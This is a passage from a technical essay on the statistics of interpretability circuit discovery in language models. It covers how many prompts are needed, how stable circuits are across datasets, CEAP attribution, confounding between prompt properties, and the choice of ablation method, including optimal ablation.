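Extending the explanation to a second prompt brings back the problems of averaging. If the attention weight in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so does the edge, and the mean of 0.5 describes neither prompt. Some nodes of the first graph may be missing from the second, and others may appear at different positions, so someone has to decide which nodes correspond, as the designer of a schema must. One can instead study the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. But many pairs of features with sizeable weights are rarely active together, so the Anthropic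 team also considered weighting each connection by how often its two features are active at the same time. Those frequencies are estimated from a sample of text, so the result again depends on the choice of population.

Prompts may also fall into groups that use different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which circuits traced separately for each IOI prompt clustered into families, apparently in part by template. A graph merged from all of these circuits could therefore mix several patterns of computation.

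## Sampling error and how many prompts are needed

A circuit for a whole task depends on averages over prompts, and those averages contain sampling error even if the model handles every prompt the same way. The error in one average is easy to calculate, but its effect on the finished circuit is harder to predict because the selection rule turns each average into a decision to keep or drop an edge.

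### The standard error of an average

If an edge's effect scores on n independent prompts have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is

SE = s/√n

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the population mean effect μ(e). Suppose an edge's scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.01, so about 95% of samples will have an average between 0.08 and 0.12. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

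The relative error is the standard error divided by the mean, which equals CV/√n. The invented edge has a CV of 1, so 100 prompts give a relative error of 10%. An edge with a CV of 0.5 would need only 25 prompts for the same relative error.

### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

An error of 10% can change whether an edge near the cut-off is selected, though it would hardly matter for a rough estimate of how much the edge contributes. The table below gives invented figures for six edges, each with a CV of 1, measured on two samples of 100 prompts. The selection rule keeps the four edges with the largest averages.

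| Edge | True mean | Average in sample 1 | Average in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.310 (kept) | 0.280 (kept) |
| B | 0.150 | 0.140 (kept) | 0.160 (kept) |
| C | 0.084 | 0.091 (kept) | 0.076 |
| D | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.085 (kept) |
| E | 0.078 | 0.081 (kept) | 0.079 (kept) |
| F | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

All twelve averages lie within one standard error of the true mean. Yet the two circuits share only three of the five edges found in either (a Jaccard index of 0.6), and neither consists of the true top four (A, B, C and D). Edges A and B are reliably selected because their means are far above the cut-off. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes the same weakness in rules that keep a fixed number of components: noise can change whether a borderline component is included.

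How much the circuit changes between samples depends on how many edges lie close to the cut-off. If their true means are evenly spread there, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, one sample should keep about 0.56 × b edges that another drops, where b is the number of edges in a band one standard error wide. If a circuit has 300 edges and the band contains 100 edges, each of two samples keeps about 56 edges that the other drops, and their Jaccard index is 244/356, or 0.69. With four times as many prompts, the band is half as wide and contains about 50 edges, so the index rises to 272/328, or 0.83.

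Pruning disconnected components can enlarge these changes. If three edges form the only path through two components, losing one edge causes pruning to remove the other two.

Ranking edges by the absolute value of their average score also favours edges with scores that vary widely across prompts. Suppose an edge contributes nothing on balance, so its true mean is zero, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and the absolute value of the edge's average is typically about 0.04. The edge will therefore outrank one with a steady score of 0.03 in about 55% of samples.

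### Prompts needed to rank two edges

We can also ask how many prompts it takes to put two edges in the right order. Let their true means be μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ the larger, and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If their scores are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n). The averages come out in the right order with 95% probability when the true gap is 1.645 times that standard error, which gives

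n = 1.645² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

For two invented edges with means of 0.10 and 0.08 and a CV of 1, the standard deviations equal the means, and n is 2.706 × 0.0164 / 0.0004, or about 111 prompts. For means of 0.080 and 0.078, n is about 8,400. The gap is ten times smaller, which alone would require 100 times as many prompts, but the slightly smaller standard deviations partly offset this. With a CV of 0.5, the two numbers fall to about 28 and 2,100.

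A model with tens of thousands of edges will usually have many close pairs near the cut-off, so identifying the last few edges in a circuit may take thousands of prompts even when a hundred are enough for the strongest ones. The calculation also covers only one pair. If a circuit depended on 20 such comparisons, each independent and 95% likely to be correct, all 20 would be correct only 36% of the time.

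Treating the scores as independent is a simplification, since researchers measure both edges on the same prompts. If both scores tend to be high on the same prompts, much of the variation cancels in the difference. Ranking an edge with a score of 0.10 above one with a score of 0.08 takes only 25 prompts if the correlation between the scores is 0.8, but about 165 if it is −0.5. Negative correlations can arise when two components substitute for each other, so that one matters mainly on prompts where the other is inactive.

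### Prompts from the same template

The formulas above also assume that the prompts are independent of one another. Prompts from one template share their syntax, their length and most of their words, so an edge's scores on them tend to be similar. The cost is the same in form as for neighbouring tokens in a document. With n prompts in total and m from each template, the average is as precise as that of

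n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. Here r is the correlation between an edge's scores on two prompts from the same template, or equivalently the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. If r is 0.2 (an invented value), 1,000 prompts from 10 templates are worth 1,000/20.8, or about 48.

Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps. Ten thousand prompts from these 10 templates would be equivalent to just under 50 independent prompts, and the upper limit for any number of prompts is 10/r, which is 50.

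The total number of prompts needed can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher adds templates or adds prompts per template. Ranking the edge of mean 0.10 above the edge of mean 0.08 takes 111 independent prompts. If r is also 0.2 for the difference between their scores, 10 templates cannot reach that precision, however many prompts each one supplies. With 23 templates, a researcher would need 111 prompts from each, or 2,553 in total. With 50 templates, four prompts from each would be enough, or 200 in total.

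The value of r differs between edges. An edge that has an effect in some templates but not in others may have an r close to 1, in which case 1,000 prompts from 10 templates provide little more information about it than 10 prompts would.

Two researchers who use the same templates can get similar circuits even if both are far from the population mean, because the choice of templates adds the same error to both samples. In the example with r = 0.2, their averages would agree as closely as if each had 1,250 independent prompts, although each estimates the population mean only as well as 48 would. This error affects claims about the task in general, but not claims about just the 10 templates used, for which the estimand is the mean over those templates.

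### How much circuits change in practice

Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested how much circuits change when the prompts change. They used three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B).

For single edges in GPT-2 small, exact patching gave scores with a CV of about 0.5, while EAP scores had a CV above 1. On IOI, EAP scores had smaller means and standard deviations than exact scores, but the difference in means was proportionally greater, so the relative variation was higher. The number of prompts needed for a given relative error is proportional to the square of the CV, so EAP would need at least four times as many prompts as exact patching. EAP is so much faster that researchers can easily run the extra prompts.

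The team then looked at whole circuits found with EAP-IG. They took the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and added more, up to 2,000, until the selected edges connected the input to the output. They repeated this on datasets that they varied in three ways:

- 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from one original dataset
- new datasets from a prompt generator
- datasets of paraphrased prompts

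The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits and the mean circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. The last column averages the published results over the five model-task pairs tested in all three ways.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 |
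| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 |

For circuits of equal size, indices of 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799 mean that two circuits share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

The last column differs from the first because the overall means cover different cases. All of them exclude GPT-2 small on greater-than, and the mean for paraphrases also excludes subject-verb agreement, because the grammar that generates those prompts is not well suited to paraphrasing. The means for the other two methods include GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the index is a perfect 1.00 but provides very little information because the circuit has only one edge.

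In a plain-language summary, Méloux and colleagues write that circuits changed dramatically in almost every case. This fits some of the bootstrap results. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the index averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs of circuits were very similar and others had almost nothing in common. The claim seems too strong for new datasets, where circuits shared nearly nine-tenths of their edges on average.

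The circuits were also very small. On the original IOI dataset, EAP-IG with its standard settings kept 7 edges in each Llama model and 20 in GPT-2 small. Replacing one edge of seven lowers the index to 0.75, and replacing three lowers it to 0.4. Many of the circuits also performed badly. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from the Llama models disagreed with the full model on at least about three-quarters of the prompts. The study therefore measures how stable the algorithm's output is, and the stability of a larger, more faithful circuit may differ.

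Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in the larger models. This comparison depends on IOI, because GPT-2 small has no greater-than results and its subject-verb agreement circuit has only one edge. On IOI, the bootstrap index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, against 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. The gap was much smaller with new datasets, at 0.88 against 0.86 and 0.76. They found no systematic difference between the two Llama models. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps also clustered around several values. They take this as a sign that the algorithm can reach distinct solutions, and connect it with non-identifiability.

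*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar test on a different kind of circuit, built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The circuits found from two random draws of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.765 for toxicity and 0.579 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*CircuitSteer* uses its circuits to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The two draws gave very similar vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Each vector averages over all the circuit's features at a layer, so replacing some of the edges changes it little. An unstable list of edges may therefore be good enough for steering, but it is poor evidence that any particular edge belongs to the mechanism.

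### Why the bootstrap gave the lowest overlap

A bootstrap dataset, made by drawing n prompts with replacement from an original dataset of n, contains only about 63% of the original's distinct prompts. Each prompt has a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, of never being drawn. The average over a bootstrap dataset has both the sampling error of the original dataset and the error from resampling it, so it estimates the population mean only about as precisely as an average over n/2 new prompts.

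The prompts missing from each bootstrap dataset cannot alone explain the low overlap. Two bootstrap datasets drawn from the same original share its sampling error, which cancels when we compare them. The remaining difference between their averages has a standard error of about s√(2/n), the same as for two new datasets of n prompts. If the datasets were the same size and came from the same population, we would expect bootstrapping and new data to give about the same overlap between circuits that depend on averages.

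More likely, the bootstrap samples and the new datasets came from different populations. For IOI and greater-than, Méloux and colleagues used a fixed dataset that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov released, along with generators from the papers that introduced the tasks. They presumably resampled the fixed dataset for the bootstrap and used the generators for the new datasets. The two sources may differ in size as well as content.

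The circuit errors support this. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on IOI, the error was 0.69 on the original dataset, both with and without bootstrapping, and 0.22 on new datasets. The other two models showed the same pattern. These circuits were therefore already inaccurate on the original dataset without bootstrapping, although the overall means might suggest that bootstrapping made them less accurate.

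The gap in overlap between bootstrap samples and new datasets was smaller on subject-verb agreement, for which Méloux and colleagues name only one source of prompts. The Llama models had indices of 0.66 and 0.69 for bootstrap samples, and 0.80 and 0.77 for new datasets. A difference in dataset size could explain the remaining gap.

The index of 0.79 for new datasets is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary sampling error in this study. If the approximation about edges near the cut-off holds for such small circuits, raising the index from 0.79 to 0.90 would take about five times as many prompts. Datasets from one generator share its templates, so the index does not capture error from the choice of templates.

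### Settings and noise

Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the data does. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the same prompts, varying the form of EAP, how scores were combined across prompts, and the type of corruption. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the Jaccard index with the median ranged from 0.086 to 1 on greater-than and from 0.071 to 1 on IOI, but never fell below 0.53 on subject-verb agreement.

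These differences often had little effect on performance. On greater-than, EAP-IG found a circuit of 16 edges when it summed scores over prompts and one of 10 edges when it took their median. Their indices with the median circuit of the seven were 0.571 and 0.086, yet both had an error of 0.20. More data won't necessarily make two such circuits more similar, because the mean and the median of an edge's scores are different quantities. For example, an edge with a large effect on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest has a median score of zero, no matter how many prompts are used.

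The team also produced 330 circuits in GPT-2 small by varying several settings and the data at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP block to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. The circuits therefore had a small, fairly constant core and differed mostly in their other edges.

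In another experiment on IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompt with noise added to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. As the amplitude rose, circuits generally became less accurate and overlapped less. Above about 0.5, they overlapped more again but performed badly, so circuits can agree without working well. The relative spread of both measures peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. Changing the amplitude changes the effect being estimated, so these differences are not strictly sampling error.

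Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the EAP family, and they encourage similar tests of other discovery methods. They describe the bootstrapped circuits as only a first approximation to the distribution of possible circuits. They also followed the common practice of finding and evaluating each circuit on the same data, so their error figures do not show how the circuits perform on unseen prompts. This practice tends to make a circuit look better than it is, because edges are more likely to be selected when their scores happen to be too high in that sample.

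### Conductance-based attribution

If approximate scores vary more than exact ones, a better approximation might make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes one, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG weights its gradients.

Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let zₖ be the activation on the edge after k steps and gₖ the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. The two scores are

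EAP-IG: Σₖ gₖ · (z_K − z₀)/K

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ · (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, an equal share of the total change in the activation. CEAP weights each gradient by the amount the activation actually changes in that step. The two scores are identical if the activation changes at a constant rate. (Both formulas measure the change from corrupted to clean, so their signs are the reverse of those of S. Ranking by absolute value removes the difference.)

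Wu and colleagues give an example in which the weighting changes the order of two edges. The first edge's activation moves from 0 to 5/3 in three steps. It moves fastest in the second step, where the metric doesn't respond to it.

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | CEAP term | EAP-IG term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
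| Total | 5/3 | | 2/3 | 10/9 |

Exact patching of this edge changes the metric by 2/3, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG gives it 10/9, because it credits the steep parts of the curve with movement that took place on the flat part. The second edge in the example changes the metric by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although its effect is smaller. (The paper prints the two EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3, three times what its definition gives, but the order is the same.)

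Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for metrics that are a sum of separate functions, one for each edge. A scoring method has additive order preservation if, for such metrics, it always gives the larger absolute score to the edge whose patching changes the metric more. Conductance has this property, but integrated gradients do not. The proof takes the limit of very small steps, where summing slope times change along the path gives the exact total change in each edge's function. The conductance score therefore equals the edge's patching effect, apart from the sign convention, so the two rankings agree.

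The theorem doesn't fully cover transformers, where the metric is not generally a sum of separate functions because attention, MLP blocks and layer normalisation can make the effect of one edge depend on another. Wu and colleagues reply that any smooth function is approximately additive for small changes, but patching often makes large changes, for which this approximation may be poor. The theorem also concerns the order of edges on a single pair of prompts. It doesn't imply that averages over different samples will agree more closely, so that had to be tested experimentally.

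They ran it on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task they drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. On average, two subsamples shared at most about a tenth of their prompts, so this is close to comparing new datasets. They also ran the discovery separately for each template, which removes differences between templates from the comparison.

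In their appendix, Wu and colleagues plot the Jaccard index against the number of edges for every model, task and template. They report that CEAP circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG circuits or more. They don't give an average gain over all conditions, so we have no single figure to compare with the 0.79 of Méloux and colleagues.

CEAP was not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, it matched the full model's behaviour with fewer edges on nearly all the subject-verb agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the scores no longer apply when a circuit is tested. Both methods score edges along a path on which the whole network moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, but testing a circuit means holding all the excluded edges at their corrupted values, so the network follows a different path. The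 similar faithfulness still rules out that CEAP gained its stability by always choosing the same irrelevant edges.

At the same number of steps, CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues chose five for GPT-2 small. CEAP needs small steps to approximate the total change accurately, so its advantage at 200 steps may not hold at five.

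### What a better estimator can remove

To see how much any improvement of this kind could achieve, write the approximate score of an edge on one prompt as S + B, where S is the exact score and B is the error of the approximation. With n independent prompts, the variance of the average is

(Var(S) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(S, B)) / n

A perfect estimator would make B zero on every prompt. This would remove the last two terms and the bias that arises when B does not average to zero. It would usually make circuits more stable too. An exception can occur when an edge's response has flattened out on every prompt. EAP can wrongly give such an edge a score of zero every time, and replacing those constant scores with accurate ones could make the circuit less stable.

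Var(S) would remain. It reflects real differences in the edge's effect between prompts, caused by factors such as changes in attention, inactive neurons and self-repair. The results for GPT-2 small give a rough idea of how much variance exact scores remove. If replacing EAP with exact scores lowers the CV from 1 to 0.5, it removes three-quarters of the relative variance. The number of prompts needed to separate means of 0.080 and 0.078 then falls from about 8,400 to about 2,100, which is still more than many studies use. EAP-IG is more accurate than EAP, so replacing it with CEAP would remove less variance.

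More prompts reduce the remaining variance if they also come from more templates. A better estimator does not change the differences between templates, because an edge's exact effect can vary from one template to another. Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to the model itself, which used different circuits for different templates in their experiments.

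## Confounding across inputs

More prompts make the estimate of a head's average effect more precise, but they don't show which property of the prompts produces that effect. Sentences that differ in grammatical number may also differ in length, vocabulary or topic. When such properties vary together, they are confounded, and an effect of one can look like an effect of another.

### What intervention settles

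Two components can be active on the same prompts without either influencing the other. For example, if a head and a neuron both respond to dates, their activations will be correlated across prompts because both depend on the text. Patching rules out this explanation by changing the head's output while keeping the prompt the same, so any change in the neuron or in the model's answer must come from the head.

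Intervention is also needed to find out whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the activations, but Arora points out in *The Hittite problem* that a successful probe shows only that the model could use the information. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a case in Qwen3.6-27B where the model apparently did not. The activation of one sparse autoencoder feature separated things the model knew about from things it did not, with an AUROC of 0.814, which means it would correctly order a random pair of one known and one unknown item about 81% of the time. Yet steering with that feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

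Patching a component can change a model's output without showing which property of the prompt the component carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the five selected heads damaged the behaviour, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of its ablation damage. Moving that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts that asked for the same operation produced a rise of 1.338. The patch had a real effect, but it carried broad features of the source prompt rather than addition in particular.

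### Separating number from length

Suppose a researcher studies subject-verb agreement with 100 prompts, half with plural subjects. She replaces one head's output with a fixed value and records how far the logit difference falls. The average fall is 0.46 for plural subjects and 0.14 for singular ones, so the head appears to respond to grammatical number. However, most plural sentences in the dataset are long, and most singular ones are short.

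| | Long sentences | Short sentences | Average over the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 0.50 (45 prompts) | 0.10 (5 prompts) | 0.46 |
| Singular subject | 0.50 (5 prompts) | 0.10 (45 prompts) | 0.14 |

Among sentences of the same length, number makes no difference. The whole gap of 0.32 comes from the mix of lengths.

A crossed design includes every combination of the two properties, ideally in equal numbers. With 25 prompts in each cell, the average fall is 0.30 for both plural and singular subjects, but it still differs by 0.40 between long and short sentences. The design also lets researchers detect interactions. If the head mattered only in long plural sentences, the fall would be 0.50 in that cell and 0.10 in the other three, and describing what the head does would require both properties.

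The researcher could also use the original dataset by comparing plural and singular subjects within each length. But two of its cells have only five prompts each, so she would need about 2.8 times as many prompts for the same precision, assuming scores vary equally in every cell. If every plural sentence were long and every singular one short, two cells would be empty and no calculation could separate the effect of plurality from that of length.

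Wang and colleagues used a crossed design to study the heads that steer IOI's name movers away from the repeated name. The output of these heads could identify that name by the word itself ("John") or by where it first appeared. In an ordinary prompt both signals point to the same name, so the team built datasets that kept, inverted or randomised the name signal and kept or inverted the position signal. They patched the heads' outputs from each dataset into ordinary prompts and measured the logit difference.

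| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by between 4.4 and 4.9 in every row, so the two signals contribute almost independently. Wang and colleagues summarised the table as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. The average error is 7% of the baseline, and position matters more than the name.

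They also tested whether the signal encoded absolute or relative position. Patching from prompts with longer openings, but the same distance between the two mentions of the name, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). This ruled out absolute position, and they expected the signal to reflect mostly relative position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, later traced it to whether the repeated name comes after "and". In a phrase like "Mary and John", the second name is always the one after "and", so swapping the names changes both the repeated name's relative position and whether it follows "and". The original design could not separate these two properties because it did not vary them independently.

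### A strong correlation with the wrong confounder

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can attribute a head's score to the wrong property of the responses. The paper examines a method for finding attention heads that cause social bias. Researchers using the method ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They label an answer unfair if the model chooses a group and fair if it declines, then score each head separately on the two sets of answers. Declining takes more words than choosing a group, so fairness is confounded with length. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the heads' fairness scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores computed from response length alone, and four further checks also suggested that the method was measuring length.

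Alam then tested this by asking the same 60 questions with added instructions to answer briefly or at length, which produced the missing combinations of long unfair answers and short fair ones. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variance in the selected heads' score, while the score's correlation with the unfair label was about 0.7, so length was not the explanation. The choice among four prompt wordings explained 64% of the variance. The wordings that produced the shortest and longest answers, about 10 and 384 tokens, both raised the score, while one that produced answers of about 165 tokens lowered it.

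The experiment did not show that the heads represent bias, either. In 59 of the 60 brief answers, the unfair label coincided with the mention of a social group, partly because the labelling rule looks for group names. The four wordings also differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Alam concludes that a correlation can show that a score is confounded but cannot identify the confounder.

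### When an average hides where an effect occurs

Confounding can also go unnoticed when researchers report only the average effect across prompts. A component can look important for a task even though removing it does nothing on half of the prompts, as in the earlier example with two interchangeable heads. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal LessWrong post, warns that the usual causal analysis can mislead researchers in this way.

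The post describes two cases of this problem. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature appeared important for IOI when averaged over all prompts. IOI prompts come in two orders, named after the sequence of the indirect object (A) and the subject (B). "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to Mary" is ABBA, and the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary" is BABA. The feature was involved only in BABA prompts, so averaging over both orders misrepresents its role in each.

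The other case concerned steering vectors. On a dataset about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly with the strength of the vector, but a significant fraction of the examples moved in the opposite direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traced some of this variation to superficial features of the questions. On some datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. Such features explained much of the variance on some datasets and very little on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between examples, including reversed effects.

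In the comments, the author suggests reporting the variance along with the mean and measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains. Suppose a feature's effect averages 0.8 on BABA prompts and 0 on ABBA prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. If the groups are equally large, the variance between them is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.04, so name order explains 80% of the total variance.

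This check requires the suspected factor to be chosen in advance. The author warns that trying many factors until one fits, or deleting prompts until the variance shrinks, would resemble p-hacking, which means searching through analyses for a significant result. High variance alone does not prove that there is a hidden factor, since some groups of prompts may be noisier than others.

One commenter replied that the problem affects any method that computes an explanation from behaviour on a chosen dataset, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Another asked whether the IOI feature's causal role was therefore spurious. The author guessed that such factors did not unduly influence the wider IOI circuit, and expected the name-order check to confirm this, but had not tested it rigorously. An effect confined to BABA prompts is still causal, but it would be a mistake to attribute it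 to all IOI prompts.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

When researchers build circuits from learned features, confounding can affect the features themselves. Activations are computed from text, so they contain its statistical patterns, including ones the model never uses. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but in the data the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. Anyone who decomposes the activations will find the curve, even though it is a fact about the data rather than the model's computation.

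A decomposition can also split structure that the model does use into the wrong units. If an activation represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately, a sparse autoencoder with four features will tend to learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because it then needs one active feature per object instead of two. Similarly, if a weighted sum of ten neurons approximates x², the model uses only the direction that the output weights read, but the activations alone don't identify that direction. These examples suggest that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation may describe the activations well but misrepresent the model's computation.

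One objection is that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output responds, which would expose the unused curve. This test is useful but incomplete, since changing a direction merely close to the one the model uses would also change the output. One could also defend "red square" as an accurate description at another level of detail, perhaps one that people find just as useful. However, individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and few researchers find them a satisfactory explanation.

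Using features trained on what the model computes next, such as transcoder features, may not solve the problem either. Anyone who proposes this also accepts the main point, that activations alone are not enough. If a layer only rotates its input, its output still contains the unused curve, and a transcoder trained on that layer will still represent it. These toy examples show that the error can happen, but not how common it is in language models.

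### The corrupted prompt is part of the question

Patching detects only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses one corruption that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes the option's content. A component that handles only the symbol may matter under the first but not the second.

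*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found a similar distinction when Gemma-2 2B had to infer from examples that it should capitalise a word. When corruptions disturbed the relation between input and output but kept the outputs capitalised, the model gave wrong answers that were still capitalised words. When they also disturbed the type of output, the model produced other tokens.

Ablation replaces a component's output without requiring a paired prompt, but the replacement value must still be chosen. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. (Some papers also use "resample" for patching from the paired corrupted prompt.) Each choice defines a different estimand, as changing the noise amplitude did for Méloux and colleagues.

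Suppose a component outputs 1 on 60% of prompts, 2 on 20% and 6 on 20%, and the loss from replacing its output equals the absolute difference between the original and new values.

| Replacement | Value written | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.20 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| Resample | 1, 2 or 6, at the usual frequencies | 1.76 |
| Best constant | 1 | 1.20 |

None of these differences comes from sampling error. Arora describes the weaknesses of the usual replacement values. A model may represent "no information" by a vector other than zero, so replacing an activation with zeros can disrupt the model in unintended ways. A mean may be a value that no real prompt produces, like 2.2 here. Resampling uses a realistic value, but from a different prompt.

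Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express the difference as a dose. They use pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the asserted attribute. Let a(x) be an activation on one statement, a(x′) its value on the partner, m their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Writing the value v then corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is 1 for the clean value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. If a(x) is 4 and a(x′) is 2, zero ablation has a dose of −3, which is well beyond a full swap. Ablating to a dataset mean of 3.5 has a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the original signal. The same two ablations would have different doses on another pair. Setting the activation to the midpoint removes the contrast between the statements on every pair, but it requires a suitable partner for each prompt.

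The choice of replacement method can determine whether a circuit appears to work. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components of a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero replacement but only 3% under resampling. The paper attributes the higher figure to removing components that oppose the predicted token, which can raise that token's logit above its level in the intact model. The success under zero replacement was therefore partly a result of the deletions rather than the circuit's own computation.

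### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how well the model could have done without a component. They distinguish two ways that replacing the component's activation can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the current prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, such as another person's name, or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, so they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing.

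1. They choose a set of prompts and a loss that compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the full model.
2. They replace the component's output with the same constant vector a on every prompt, so that the replacement contains no information about the particular prompt.
3. They start from the component's mean output and adjust a by gradient descent to make the average loss as small as possible.
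4. They take the remaining loss as the component's importance.

In symbols, if M(X) is the full model's prediction and M(X, a) its prediction with the constant in place,

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

The loss at a* cannot exceed the loss under zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, and a* is the constant with the lowest loss. Resampling draws a value independently of the prompt, so its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for constant values, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the table above, the best constant has a loss of 1.20 and resampling has a loss of 1.76. Both methods delete all information about the prompt, so Li and Janson would attribute the extra 0.56 to spoofing. The proof does not cover patching from a paired corrupted prompt, because that replacement depends on the original prompt and may preserve information about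 it.

For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from paired corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. It may therefore be a reasonable substitute on tasks where nobody can write good corrupted prompts.

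Li and Janson evaluate a circuit by jointly fitting one constant for each component with excluded edges. Under this method, called optimal ablation, the best loss for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges was 32% lower than with paired corrupted prompts and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand also looked much better. The best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had inflated the earlier losses, which is plausible but assumes that the manual circuits contain the important components.

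Optimal ablation can also miss a component whose only function is the same for every prompt in the task, such as making names more likely outputs in IOI, because a constant can replace it. Zero ablation could detect such a component, but it would cause more spoofing. The best constants depend on the prompts and on which edges are missing, so algorithms like ACDC, which test many candidate circuits, would have to fit new constants for each one.

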